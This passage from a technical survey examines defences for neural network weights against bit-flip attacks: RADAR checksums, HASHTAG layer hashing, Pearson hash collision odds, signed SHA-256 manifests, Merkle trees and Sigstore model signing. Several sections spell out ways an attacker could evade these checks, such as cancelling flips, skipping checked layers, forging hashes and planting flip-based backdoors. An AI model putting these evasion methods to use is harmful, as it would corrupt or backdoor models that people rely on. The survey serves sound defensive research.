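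RADAR's groups are easy to work out, though, because in each layer they depend on a single distance, which an attacker can guess or find by trial. Rahaman and colleagues instead use a secret shuffle π of each layer and assign weight i to codeword ⌊π(i)/G⌋. The same rule would work for checksum groups. With a running sum for each group, the weights could still arrive in their normal order, and the shuffle would only determine which sum each one is added to. Rahaman and colleagues prove that if an attacker makes F flips without knowing the shuffle, the expected number of flips in the most heavily hit of C codewords grows no faster than F/C + log C/log log C. They apply the shuffle to an error-correcting code, so the overhead it would add to a checksum remains unmeasured.

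### How many flips it catches

Li and colleagues ran 100 attacks on each model, each flipping ten bits, and tested detection with groups of 4 to 64 weights in ResNet-20 and 64 to 1,024 in ResNet-18. Without interleaving, the check detected nearly all ten flips in ResNet-20 when the groups were small, but only about seven with groups of 64. Interleaving improved detection for the larger groups. In ResNet-18 with interleaving, the check detected about 9.5 of the ten flips even with large groups, and the paper's headline figure is 9.6.

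The ResNet-20 result shows that the flips are less scattered than they first appear. The model has about 4,200 groups of 64. If ten flips fell uniformly at random, two would share a group in about 1% of attacks, and the check would miss about 0.01 flips per attack. In the experiment it missed about three. Rahaman and colleagues found that PBFA targets sensitive weights clustered in a few early layers. Interleaving within a small layer can do little to spread out the flips. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has only 432 weights, which make seven groups of 64. Smaller groups in the small layers would help and need hardly any storage. With groups of eight, that layer would have 54 check values, which take 14 bytes.

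In ResNet-18 the remaining misses probably have a different cause. Of the 1,000 flips in the original count, 87 were not in the MSB. If all 87 were in the second-highest bit, the check would miss about half of them, or 4.4% of all flips. It would then detect an average of 9.57 flips out of ten, almost exactly what the experiment found.

Missing a few flips is different from missing an attack, because one failed group is enough to raise an alarm. Li and colleagues measured how often all the flips escape in a layer of 512 weights, flipping ten random MSBs in each of a million trials. The check missed everything about once in 100,000 trials with groups of 32 and once in a million with groups of 16. A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Ten flips can form five pairs in 945 ways. With C groups, each pair shares a group with probability 1/C and then escapes with probability 1/2, so

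P(all missed) ≈ 945/(2C)⁵.

The rate is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ for 16 groups and 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ for 32. It would be far lower in a full-sized model if the flips were random, but PBFA's flips aren't, so the small test is better evidence about random MSB faults than about attacks.

Kummer and colleagues carried out an independent test on graph neural networks that predict properties of molecules. They used 8-bit weights, groups of 16, two-bit check values and between 5 and 55 flips, on six datasets. One attack was PBFA. The other, IBFA, chooses flips that make the network give similar outputs for different graphs. The table gives the average share of individual flips that RADAR caught:

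| Dataset | PBFA | IBFA |
|---|---|---|
| bace | 97% | 63% |
| hiv | 98% | 85% |
| muv | 99% | 88% |
| pcba | 98% | 68% |
| tox21 | 69% | 95% |
| toxcast | 98% | 95% |

RADAR caught at least one flip in every attack, so it flagged them all. The low figures matter if the system continues running after repairing only the groups that failed. Kummer and colleagues don't break the misses down by bit position or by group, so it isn't clear whether the misses come from flips in lower bits or from pairs that cancelled. They mention neither interleaving nor masking in describing RADAR, and if they left out interleaving, that may have lowered the figures.

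Their own scheme, Crossfire, adds up every row and every column of a weight matrix and stores a two-byte hash of each sum. It caught between 89% and 99% of flips across both attacks, doing much better than RADAR where RADAR was weak and slightly worse in a few other cases. Because Crossfire hashes the full sum, even a single flip in a low-order bit nearly always changes the hash. Two flips that cancel within a row still change two column sums. Four flips at the corners of a rectangle can cancel in both directions, leaving all the sums and their hashes unchanged. To detect such flips, Crossfire also stores a hash of each whole matrix.

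### What it costs compared with a CRC

Li and colleagues estimated the running time with gem5, a processor simulator. They modeled eight Arm Cortex-M4F cores at 1 GHz, processing one image at a time. For comparison, they used CRCs long enough to detect every one-bit and two-bit error in a group.

| | ResNet-20, groups of 8 | ResNet-18, groups of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference without a check | 66.3 ms | 3.268 s |
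| Added by RADAR, no interleaving | 3.56% | 0.58% |
| Added by RADAR with interleaving | 5.27% | 1.83% |
| Added by CRC | 27% | 9.7% |
| Reference values, RADAR | 8.2 KB | 5.6 KB |
| Reference values, CRC | 28.7 KB | 36.4 KB |

In the published abstract, Li and colleagues report that RADAR adds less than 1% to inference time and detects 9.6 out of ten flips. These figures come from different configurations. The time is for ResNet-18 without interleaving, which triples the added time, but the paper attributes the detection rate to masking and interleaving together. With both, RADAR detects about 9.6 flips on ResNet-18 and adds 1.83% to inference time.

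The CRC takes about five times as long as RADAR in both models, but it catches any one or two flips in a group, whichever bits they hit, while RADAR is only guaranteed to catch a single MSB flip. Restricting the CRC to the MSBs of ResNet-18 cut its storage to 28 KB but hardly changed the time. These timings are for software on a small processor, and a chip with a CRC circuit would narrow the gap.

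An option between the two, which Li and colleagues didn't measure, is to store nine bits of the sum instead of two. This would catch any single bit flip, whatever the bit's position, and would take little extra time because the program already computes the whole sum. In ResNet-18 the reference values would grow from 5.6 KB to about 25 KB, still less than the CRC needs. With groups of eight, as in ResNet-20, they would take up about 37 KB, more than the CRC needs.

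The timings depend heavily on how often the network reuses each weight. A convolutional network multiplies most weights many times per image, so one extra addition per weight adds relatively little work. Li and colleagues note that processing several images together reduces the relative overhead further. A language model generating text for one user multiplies most weights only once per token, so the same addition is a much larger share of the arithmetic. How much this slows generation would depend on whether the processor has spare arithmetic capacity while it waits for memory.

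### Attackers who work around it

Li and colleagues added ten cancelling flips to PBFA's ten, but these did little against interleaving because the attacker didn't know which weights shared a group. They didn't report the harder case of an attacker who knows the groups but not the signs. About half of the ten pairs should then escape detection. The system would almost certainly raise an alarm, but zeroing only the groups that fail the check would leave around five of the damaging flips in place. Five PBFA flips can lower ResNet-20's accuracy from 90% to 41%, and ResNet-18's from 70% to 6%.

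The attacker can also avoid the MSB. Li and colleagues found that about 30 flips in the second-highest bit do as much damage to ResNet-20 as ten in the MSB. Their reply is to keep a third bit,

S_C = ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2,

which changes whenever one second-highest bit in the group flips. It increases the storage by half. They report that it works but give no detection rates, and two such flips can still cancel. Even the two-bit check would be very likely to raise an alarm. If the 30 flips fall in different groups and each has an even chance of escaping, all of them escape about once in a billion attacks. The third bit is more useful for repair, since without it around 15 of the flips would stay in the model.

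Backdoors are harder to catch this way because they don't need large weight changes. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes a backdoor in ResNet-20 that takes ten flips, each in a different memory page. After the flips, the model gave the attacker's answer on about 93% of inputs containing the trigger. The paper argues that an attacker could add a rule against flipping MSBs to bypass RADAR, but it doesn't test this. Avoiding only the MSB would not be enough, because ten flips in the second-highest bit, each in its own group, would all escape detection only about once in 1,024 attempts. If all ten were in the bit worth 16, they would escape about 26% of the time. It is an open question whether a working backdoor can rely on such small changes and on memory cells that happen to flip in the right places.

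The same paper estimates that protecting all eight bits would raise the time overhead for ResNet-20 to 40%, assuming the overhead grows in proportion to the number of protected bits. This estimate looks too high for RADAR, which already adds up complete 8-bit weights, so keeping more bits of the sum mainly takes more storage.

*DeepNcode* (2024), which proposes a different way of encoding weights, objects that RADAR relies on secure on-chip memory and on the attacker not altering the two-bit check values. The objection is justified if someone stores the reference values in DRAM to save space. Flipping one MSB always changes S_B and changes S_A about half the time, so an attacker who also flipped S_B in the stored reference value would escape detection in about half of all cases.

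### Weights and models outside the tests

RADAR covers only the 8-bit weights and leaves out the small high-precision tensors that Abumandour and colleagues attacked. If its formula were applied unchanged to 32-bit biases, it would miss single flips in the 23 highest bits (bit 9 upwards), where flips do the most damage. Flipping any of these bits changes the sum by a multiple of 512, which leaves the two stored bits unchanged. These tensors are small enough to protect with a CRC or a cryptographic digest over all their bits.

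Li and colleagues tested RADAR with simulated bit flips on only two image classifiers, both with 8-bit weights. Kummer and colleagues added tests on graph networks, also with 8-bit weights. Nobody appears to have published a test of RADAR on a language model, on floating-point weights or on a graphics card. Qi and colleagues list RADAR among earlier defences that protect only model weights, whereas their own scheme also protects a language model's intermediate results.

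The method should work for other number formats with different constants. For 4-bit integers, an MSB flip changes the weight by 8, so the program would keep ⌊M/8⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/16⌋ mod 2. The scale factors for 4-bit weights are usually floating-point numbers and need a separate check.

Summing the weights in floating point would be unreliable, because the rounding depends on the order of the additions and a graphics card may change that order. A program can instead read each weight's 16 bits as an integer and add the integers exactly. In FP16, the exponent occupies bits 10 to 14 and the sign is bit 15. Storing bits 10 to 16 of the sum, seven bits per group, would catch any single flip in the sign or exponent. In BF16, the exponent starts at bit 7, so catching the same flips takes ten bits per group.

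Running sums suit language models because, as Qi and colleagues found, these models read nearly all their data in ordered streams while generating text. At two bits per 512 weights, a model with seven billion weights would need about 3.4 MB of trusted storage. The detection rate is harder to predict because it depends on which bits attacks on language models target and how closely those bits cluster. The only published counts of that kind for RADAR come from the two image classifiers.

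## Hashing only the most vulnerable layers or weights

Computing a checksum for every group of weights requires reading the whole model. If attacks tend to change the same few layers, a program can check only those and skip most of the reading, but it can't detect a change anywhere else. HASHTAG, which Javaheripi and Koushanfar designed for small embedded devices, takes this approach. Before deployment, the owner ranks the layers by vulnerability, hashes the top few and stores a one-byte reference value for each. On the device, a program hashes the same layers again during each inference. If a hash doesn't match its reference value, the program raises an alarm and the user reloads the weights.

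### Ranking the layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar first studied where PBFA's flips fall by running 50 attacks on ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 at each of several weight widths. They found that the flips usually reversed the weight's sign and that, on average, no layer took more than about five flips in one attack, and they used both findings to design the ranking.

The sensitivity of a weight p is the squared change in the model's error L when p changes sign and everything else stays the same:

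S(p) = (L(p) − L(−p))².

Computing this exactly would mean running the model once for every weight. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates it from the gradient g = ∂L/∂p instead. Going from p to −p is a step of −2p, so

L(−p) ≈ L(p) − 2pg, and therefore S(p) ≈ 4(pg)².

The factor of 4 is the same for every weight, so (pg)² ranks the weights in the same order. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to get gradients, gives g for every weight. Javaheripi and Koushanfar run it on 20 held-out images per class. A layer's score is the average of its five highest values, since an attack seldom needs more than five weights in one layer. In ResNet-20, layers 1 and 7 had the highest scores and also received most of the bit flips across 50 attacks.

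The formula fits floating-point weights better than the 8-bit weights used in the experiments. Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point number turns p into −p, but flipping the MSB of an 8-bit weight reverses its sign without changing its magnitude only for 64 and −64. For a stored 5, the score is based on a change of 10 steps, but the flip changes the weight by 128. The score is therefore too low for small weights, which Li and colleagues found that PBFA usually targets.

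A better score would multiply the gradient by the change that a flip causes. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), an attack that ruins a language model with one flip, already ranks weights this way. It multiplies |g| by the largest change that one flip can make without pushing the weight outside its layer's normal range. A defender could rank layers in the same way.

### The Pearson hash

HASHTAG uses the Pearson hash, which needs only a table lookup and an XOR for each byte. The table T lists the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. The program starts with h₀ = 0 and reads the layer's weights one byte at a time, in a secret order:

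hᵢ = T[hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ].

The last h is the hash. A smaller version with three-bit values works the same way and needs a table of only eight entries:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

For the weights 5, 1 and 4, the steps are T[0 ⊕ 5] = T[5] = 7, then T[7 ⊕ 1] = T[6] = 4, then T[4 ⊕ 4] = T[0] = 6, so the hash is 6.

| Weights | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ (the hash) |
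|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 4 (clean) | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 4 (top bit of the 5 flipped) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 (top bits of the 5 and the 4 flipped) | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The check catches the single flip but misses the pair. Whether it catches a pair depends on the order in which the program reads the weights. If the program reads the middle weight, then the last, then the first, the clean hash is 2 and the same two flips change it to 1, so the check catches them.

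### The chance of a miss

The hash always detects a change to a single byte, however many of its bits flip. If only byte m changes, the value of h before that byte is the same as in the clean model, so h ⊕ xₘ differs. The new h also differs, because T never maps two inputs to the same output. Every later step applies the same XOR and the same table to both values of h, so they stay different and the final hashes do not match.

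When several bytes change, a later change can undo the effect of an earlier one. Let mₖ be the chance that h is back to its clean value after k altered bytes, and suppose each altered byte is equally likely to take any of the 255 values other than its own. One altered byte always leaves h wrong, so m₁ = 0. After that, h can only return to its clean value if it was wrong before, and exactly one of the 255 new values brings it back:

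mₖ = (1 − mₖ₋₁)/255.

The probability that the hash misses a change is 1/255 when two bytes are altered and quickly approaches 1/256 as more are altered. Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested this by changing 2 to 16 random values in a stream of 1,000, and the miss rate approached 0.004 in every case. Adding a second hash with a different table would lower the miss rate to about 1 in 65,000.

If an attacker alters several weights in each of l checked layers, the probability that all l hashes still match and the attack goes undetected is (1/256)ˡ. The probability of detection is therefore 1 − (1/256)ˡ, or 99.6% for one layer and 99.998% for two. The paper mistakenly presents (1/256)ˡ as a lower bound on detection, which would make detection rarer as the attacker changed more layers. The paper also lets l count every layer with several altered weights, but only hashed layers contribute to detection.

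### Results on six image classifiers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked six 8-bit networks 50 times each, continuing each attack until accuracy fell below random guessing. They counted an attack as detected if at least one hash changed. They timed the check on a Jetson TX2, a small board with an Arm processor and an NVIDIA GPU.

| Network | Layers | Average flips per attack | Layers checked for 100% detection | Time for the check | Inference on the GPU |
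|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 11 | 90 | 1 | 0.1 ms | 110.7 ms |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.1 ms | 59.4 ms |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 | 1.3 ms | 240.7 ms |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 0.7 ms | 198.5 ms |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 9 | 3 | 1.8 ms | 229.7 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 | 0.1 ms | 182.2 ms |

Each checked layer takes 257 bytes of storage, 256 for its table and one for its hash, so even MobileNetV2 needs less than 1.3 KB. Intact weights always give the same hash, so there were no false alarms. Catching every bit flip required checking eight layers in ResNet-20 and seven in ResNet-18, more than catching every attack required.

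The numbers of checked layers are the smallest that caught all of these same attacks. A deployer has to choose the number in advance and should add a margin, particularly for a network like MobileNetV2, where an attack makes only three flips and checking three layers caught 96.2% of attacks. Fifty attacks is also a small sample, since a check that misses 6% of attacks would still catch all 50 about one time in 20.

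Skipping layers saves a lot of time because each step of the hash needs the result of the one before. At 2.5 nanoseconds per byte, a plausible speed for that Arm processor, one core would need around 30 milliseconds to hash all of ResNet-18, compared with the reported 0.7 milliseconds for two layers. A language model with seven billion 8-bit weights would take more than 17 seconds.

### How secret the ordering is

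Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that an attacker who obtains the hash tables still can't reproduce the hashes without knowing the order of the weights. This protection depends on how many orders the attacker would have to try. The paper's example reads a convolution layer along its output channels first. The layer's weights form a four-dimensional array, so there are only 24 ways to nest the loops that read them, or 384 if each loop can also run backwards. The weight matrices in a language model have two dimensions, so there are only eight orders, including those with backwards loops.

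An attacker with the table and the clean weights could pick one of the 24 orders and find flips that leave the hash unchanged under that order. These flips would escape detection about 4.5% of the time, nearly 12 times the claimed rate. With eight possible orders, they would escape about 13% of the time. The attacker could improve these odds by searching for flips that pass under several orders.

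If the table and the order both leak, the attacker no longer has to guess. Let h be the clean value just before weight n and h̃ the value after the damaging flips. The hash returns to normal if weight n changes from xₙ to

x̃ₙ = xₙ ⊕ h ⊕ h̃.

The attacker can choose any later weight in the order to hide the damage. With a random table, h ⊕ h̃ is about equally likely to be any of the 255 nonzero patterns, one of which flips only the lowest bit. If the damage comes early in a layer of 100,000 weights, there should be nearly 400 later weights where a single harmless-looking flip hides it from the hash. An attacker with write access can use any of them, but a Rowhammer attacker needs the lowest bit of one of them to sit in a flippable cell.

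A full shuffle of the layer, like the keyed one Rahaman and colleagues use for their codewords, would make the order impossible to guess. It would add more overhead here than with a checksum, because the Pearson hash has to receive the weights in the secret order, so the program would jump around in memory. The paper's claim that the ordering adds no overhead holds only for simple, regular orders.

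### Attackers who avoid the checked layers

HASHTAG's threat model allows the attacker to know which layers the program checks, but the evaluation uses the public PBFA code, which searches every layer. An attacker who knew the checked layers could leave them out of the search. The hashes of those layers would then all match, and the detection rate would be zero regardless of hash length. Javaheripi and Koushanfar didn't test how much damage such an attacker could still do.

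A later experiment on robot control gives some idea. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. To test a defence, they removed the protected weights from the attacker's options and ran the search again, which is also how an attacker would avoid a check. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the movement commands far enough from the clean ones:

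| Weights the attacker can't use | Share of weights | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3 |
| Output head | 2.3% | 3 |
| Output head and layer 1 | 5.3% | 100 |
| Layers 0 to 5 | 20.6% | 100 |

Protecting only the output head didn't help, because the attack's search moved to layer 1. In simulated tasks, the clean model succeeded 90% of the time, and three flips reduced an unprotected model's success rate to zero. Protecting only layer 1, which holds 3.1% of the weights, kept the success rate at 60% after 100 flips. The choice of weights mattered, because protecting a random slice of the same size left only 10% success after three flips.

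The approach failed on π₀, a robot model that produces its movements through repeated small corrections. Gao and colleagues protected 14% of the part that generates movements, but the attack still worked by targeting other weights. Even an unprotected π₀ takes about 100 bit flips to break.

Needing 100 flips instead of three is a serious obstacle for an attacker when usable memory cells are scarce, but not for one who can write to memory directly. Protecting only the most vulnerable weights is also less of an obstacle in language models where a single flip is enough. In the 16-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, Guo and colleagues found 52 bits, any one of which could reduce accuracy on a multiple-choice test to below chance when flipped. Many of them were in one weight matrix of layer 1. When the search excluded that matrix, it still found 18 such bits, mostly in the matching matrix of layer 0.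 There may be more, because each round of the search tests only its 100 best candidates.

The layers at risk also depend on what the attacker wants. *TFL*, by the same team, makes a model give a chosen false answer to a particular question while leaving its other answers mostly unchanged. Guo and colleagues could confine this attack to the output head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into words. In Qwen3-8B, the attack took four flips whether they searched only the head or the whole model. In a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, it took seven flips when they searched only the head and nine when they searched the whole model. A check that covers only layers 0 and 1, where the most destructive flips in Llama-3.1-8B lie, would miss an attack confined to the head.

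### Whether anyone can rank a language model's layers reliably

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, compared five published ways of finding critical bits. They took the top 64 bits from each method in each of three language models, converted the affected weights to 8 bits, and flipped one bit at a time. The table shows how many of the 64 flips reduced accuracy on exam questions by at least a tenth of its original value:

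| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNL (needs no data) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1-DNL (needs no data) | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| GDF | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| Progressive bit search (used in PBFA) | 4 | 5 | 45 |

AttentionBreaker, an evolutionary search, picked damaging bits almost every time in two models but never in Gemma, even though the progressive search found five there. A defender who tested Gemma only with AttentionBreaker would wrongly conclude that no single flip could do much harm. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods, since most of them look for sets of flips that work together. Wang and colleagues also don't report which layers the bits came from. Even so, the results are a reason not to choose which layers to check from a single ranking.

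Damaging bits carried over to related models. When Wang and colleagues flipped the same 64 AttentionBreaker bits in three image-and-text models built on Llama-2-7B, every flip cut accuracy by at least half. An attacker can therefore search a public model and use the results against a private model built from it. The private model's owner can use the same search to decide what to check.

To rank layers by their vulnerability to random faults, Rahaman and colleagues flip random bits in one layer at a time and measure the drop in accuracy. For attacks on language models, they add up |pg| over each layer, because ranking by weight size would miss the small attention matrices that those attacks target. Their error-correcting scheme generally covers 20% to 40% of a model, far more than the few layers HASHTAG protects. But they assume that errors land only in the protected layers, so their work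 leaves open the same question as HASHTAG's tests.

### Checking single weights instead of layers

A program can also select individual weights. Liu, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators*, encode only the sensitive weights and make use of the fact that an attack's bit flips tend to fall close together. According to Javaheripi and Koushanfar, the method picks the weights with the largest gradients and trains a classifier to recognise altered ones. In a layer with one scale factor, every MSB flip changes the weight by the same amount, so the size of the gradient predicts the damage better than HASHTAG's score does.

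A classifier makes mistakes that a hash doesn't. In the figures that Javaheripi and Koushanfar quote, the detector caught 96% of attacks on ResNet-20 and all attacks on ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, but raised false alarms on 12%, 4% and 6% of intact models, respectively. It also needed between 26 and 302 KB of storage. In return, Liu and colleagues aim to distinguish attacks from harmless random bit flips, whereas a hash raises the same alarm for both. This distinction could prevent needless reloads on a device with frequent memory errors, but at these rates the false alarms might cause more reloads than it prevents.

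*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) tested protecting the sign bits of the largest weights in 16 networks that had each lost at least half their accuracy when 100,000 random sign bits were flipped. Protecting between 1% and 20% of the sign bits this way greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, while protecting a random 20% left the networks highly vulnerable. The test used random flips, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker avoids the protected weights. Size also isn't a good guide to which weights need protection in 8-bit models, where PBFA mostly targets small weights.

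Another approach is to create vulnerable weights on purpose. *DeepNcode* describes NeuroPots, a defence that plants decoy weights that look like good targets and checks only those. It adds less than 10% to the running time but reduces accuracy somewhat. Like the other partial checks, it depends on the attacker not knowing, or not caring, which weights it checks.

### Covering the remaining layers in turn

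A deployer can hash the sensitive layers on every inference and check the others a piece at a time, which keeps most of the time saving and leaves no layer permanently unchecked. At 2.5 nanoseconds per byte, one extra millisecond per inference covers about 400,000 weights, so checking all of ResNet-18 takes about 30 inferences. An attacker who avoids the sensitive layers therefore has at most about 30 inferences before the program checks the altered weights. This method also catches random faults, which Javaheripi and Koushanfar exclude from their threat model and which hashing a fixed selection of layers mostly misses. A model with seven billion weights would take 17,500 inferences to check at the same rate, so a large model needs a faster hash or hardware that checks weights as it reads them.

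## Verifying the whole model with cryptographic hashes and signatures

Hashing every weight with SHA-256 leaves an attacker no unchecked layer to target, and the check doesn't depend on a secret. But hashing a large model takes time, which limits how often a system can repeat the check.

### From tensors to a signed manifest

1. Fix the exact bytes of every tensor: its number type, byte order, shape, order of elements and padding.
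2. Hash each tensor's bytes with SHA-256.
3. Write a manifest, a file that lists every tensor's name, format and digest, together with the model's version number.
4. Sign the manifest with the private key, on a machine that doesn't serve the model.
5. At load, verify the signature, hash the weights in memory and compare each digest with the manifest. Put the manifest's own 32-byte digest in trusted storage.
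6. During service, keep hashing the weights and comparing them with the manifest.

The first step matters because a hash depends on bytes, not on numerical values. For example, a matrix of 8-bit weights with rows (5, −12) and (30, 7) has the hexadecimal bytes 05 F4 1E 07 when stored row by row, but 05 1E F4 07 when stored column by column. The two orders give unrelated digests. Floating-point formats also have two zeros, +0 and −0, which are numerically equal but differ in one bit.

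The manifest has to include the small high-precision tensors and the scale factors as well as the large weight matrices. If it lists tensors by name, the check can also detect when an attacker has swapped two tensors of the same size.

A system needs to verify the signature only once per manifest, because the signature covers the manifest, which doesn't change while the model runs. Later checks hash the manifest, compare the result with the 32 bytes in trusted storage, and then hash the weights. Only the last step takes longer for a larger model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which describes a system that hashes and signs models on a graphics card, reports that signing a 558-byte record with one digest for the whole model took 8.94 milliseconds. With a digest for each of the 932 layers of ResNet-152, the record grew to 294 KB and signing took 38.4 milliseconds. Hashing GPT2-XL, a language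 model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on the main processor, depending on the hash function.

Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory to sign there. An attack like GPUBreach could read the key, so signing on a separate machine is safer.

### Hash trees

SHA-256 processes its input 64 bytes at a time, and each step needs the result of the one before. A single digest over a 14 GB model therefore keeps one processor core busy while the others wait. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this by hashing blocks separately and then hashing the digests together in pairs. With H for SHA-256, ‖ for joining two strings and eight blocks B₁ to B₈:

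| Level | Digests |
|---|---|
| Blocks | h₁ = H(B₁), h₂ = H(B₂), …, h₈ = H(B₈) |
| Pairs | h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆), h₇₈ = H(h₇ ‖ h₈) |
| Halves | h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈) |
| Root | H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈) |

Eight cores can hash the eight blocks at the same time. A program can also check block 3 alone, using the stored values of h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. It hashes the block, computes h₃₄, h₁₋₄ and the root in turn, and compares the result with the trusted root.

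The tree also helps find the damage. Suppose block 6 has changed. The recomputed root differs from the reference, and so does h₅₋₈, while h₁₋₄ matches. One level down, h₅₆ differs and h₇₈ matches. Below that, h₅ matches and h₆ differs, so only block 6 needs repair.

Only the root has to be in trusted storage. The other reference digests can stay in ordinary memory, because the program can check them by hashing up to the root. An attacker who changes one causes a false alarm but doesn't hide an altered block. With the 8,192-byte blocks that Gan and Ghodsi use, a 14 GB model has about 1.7 million blocks and its tree takes 109 MB. Checking one block on its own uses 21 stored digests and adds about a third to the hashing needed for the block itself.

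The root differs from the SHA-256 digest of the whole file, so the reference and the check must use the same tree and block size. The program should also put a different prefix before blocks than before pairs of digests. Otherwise, an attacker could pass off a pair of digests as a 64-byte block of weights without changing the root.

On a graphics card, each tensor occupies one continuous stretch of memory, but PyTorch, the most common framework, scatters the tensors across the card. Gan and Ghodsi tried copying them into one buffer before hashing, which needs an extra 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL. Hashing them in place needs only 54 MB extra and was usually faster. It is also more secure, because the program hashes the bytes the model uses, not a copy.

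Sentry's largest speedup, up to 500 times the main processor's speed, comes from a lattice hash, which adds up the block digests instead of arranging them in a tree and uses sums of only 64 bytes. As with any sum, an attacker can look for changes that cancel, a weakness the tree doesn't have. GPT2-XL has about 2²⁰ blocks. If an attacker can change unimportant bits in all of them, a standard method called the generalised birthday attack should need about 2⁴⁴ steps, a feasible number, to find a combination of changes that restores the sum.

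### How developers sign model files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. The format lists all of a model's files with their hashes, including the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model), and one signature covers the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.

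Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how the signature file is built. A statement lists the files and digests, an envelope joins the statement to its signature, and an outer bundle adds what a user needs to verify the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

Developers can sign models with their own keys or use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training program obtains a certificate tied to the developer's or the program's identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature and certificate, so a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name. Users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

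The verification program described in Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* checks the signature and then hashes the files again. The user has to specify whose signature to accept, because anyone can sign an altered model with their own identity. IBM signs some of its Granite models and tells users which identity to require. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October, is still labeled "alpha".

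The methods above check files rather than live memory. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs model files at rest and doesn't cover a model's outputs. Sentry gets closer to the running model because it hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory, but Gan and Ghodsi consider only tampering that happens before then.

### When memory and file don't match

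The bytes in memory often differ from those in the signed file even without tampering. Inference software may rearrange a weight matrix into tiles that suit the GPU or pad it to a convenient size, which changes the digest even though the weights are the same.

If the loader quantizes 16-bit weights to 8-bit ones, the file's digests can't be used to check the weights in memory. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that every such transformation requires new measurements and a new signature. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, document quantization by hashing the model before and after, and protected hardware signs a record that links the two.

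When a model is split over several GPUs, no single GPU holds all the weights, so the manifest has to list a hash for each device's slice. The slices change with the number of devices. Some small tensors, such as normalization weights, usually exist in full on every device. Each copy needs its own check, because a bit flip damages only one of them.

Adapters also complicate verification. A low-rank adapter is a pair of small matrices A and B that specialise a model for some task. Merging it replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, which changes most of the matrix's bytes. Subtracting BA later may not restore the original bytes, because of rounding. A deployer can keep the adapter separate and list both parts in one manifest, or make a new manifest for each merged model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses a simpler method. It hashes the base model and its adapter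 together only once, at startup, and reuses that digest for every later inference.

One procedure handles all these cases. On a trusted machine, the deployer verifies the signed file, loads it with the software and settings used in service, hashes the resulting contents of memory, and signs a second manifest containing those hashes. The procedure works only if the loader produces identical bytes every time, which the deployer can test by running it on two machines. Each combination of software version, GPU type, number of devices and adapter may need its own manifest.

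### Two systems that use SHA-256

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 32 billion weights using volunteers' computers around the world. Trusted machines updated the weights and sent each new version in pieces through relay servers to the volunteers' computers. These computers, called inference workers, used the weights to generate text for further training.

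Each worker assembles the pieces and compares the SHA-256 digest of the result with one from the training machines. If the digests differ, the worker discards the weights and tries the next available version, because the same version would probably be out of date before a second download finished. The check protects honest workers, who risk a penalty for submitting text generated with the wrong weights. A dishonest worker can skip it, so the project also checks the workers' results. The reference digest travels through the same relay servers as the weights, so a compromised relay could replace both. Jaghouar and colleagues assume that the relays are trustworthy, but a signature on the digest would make that assumption unnecessary.

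The one-time check that Wang and colleagues tested against BridgeHammer hashes the weights in memory instead of the file, just before the first inference, and cancels the request if the digest is wrong. Dividing the size of each model by the median time gives the speed:

| 8-bit model | Weights | Time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 262 KiB | 2.42 ms | 106 MiB/s |
| VGG-16 | 14.3 MiB | 111 ms | 129 MiB/s |
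| ResNet-50 | 24.3 MiB | 206 ms | 118 MiB/s |

At about 120 MiB/s, checking a 14 GB language model would take nearly two minutes. That is tolerable once at startup but too slow to repeat before every answer.

### How much faster hashing can be

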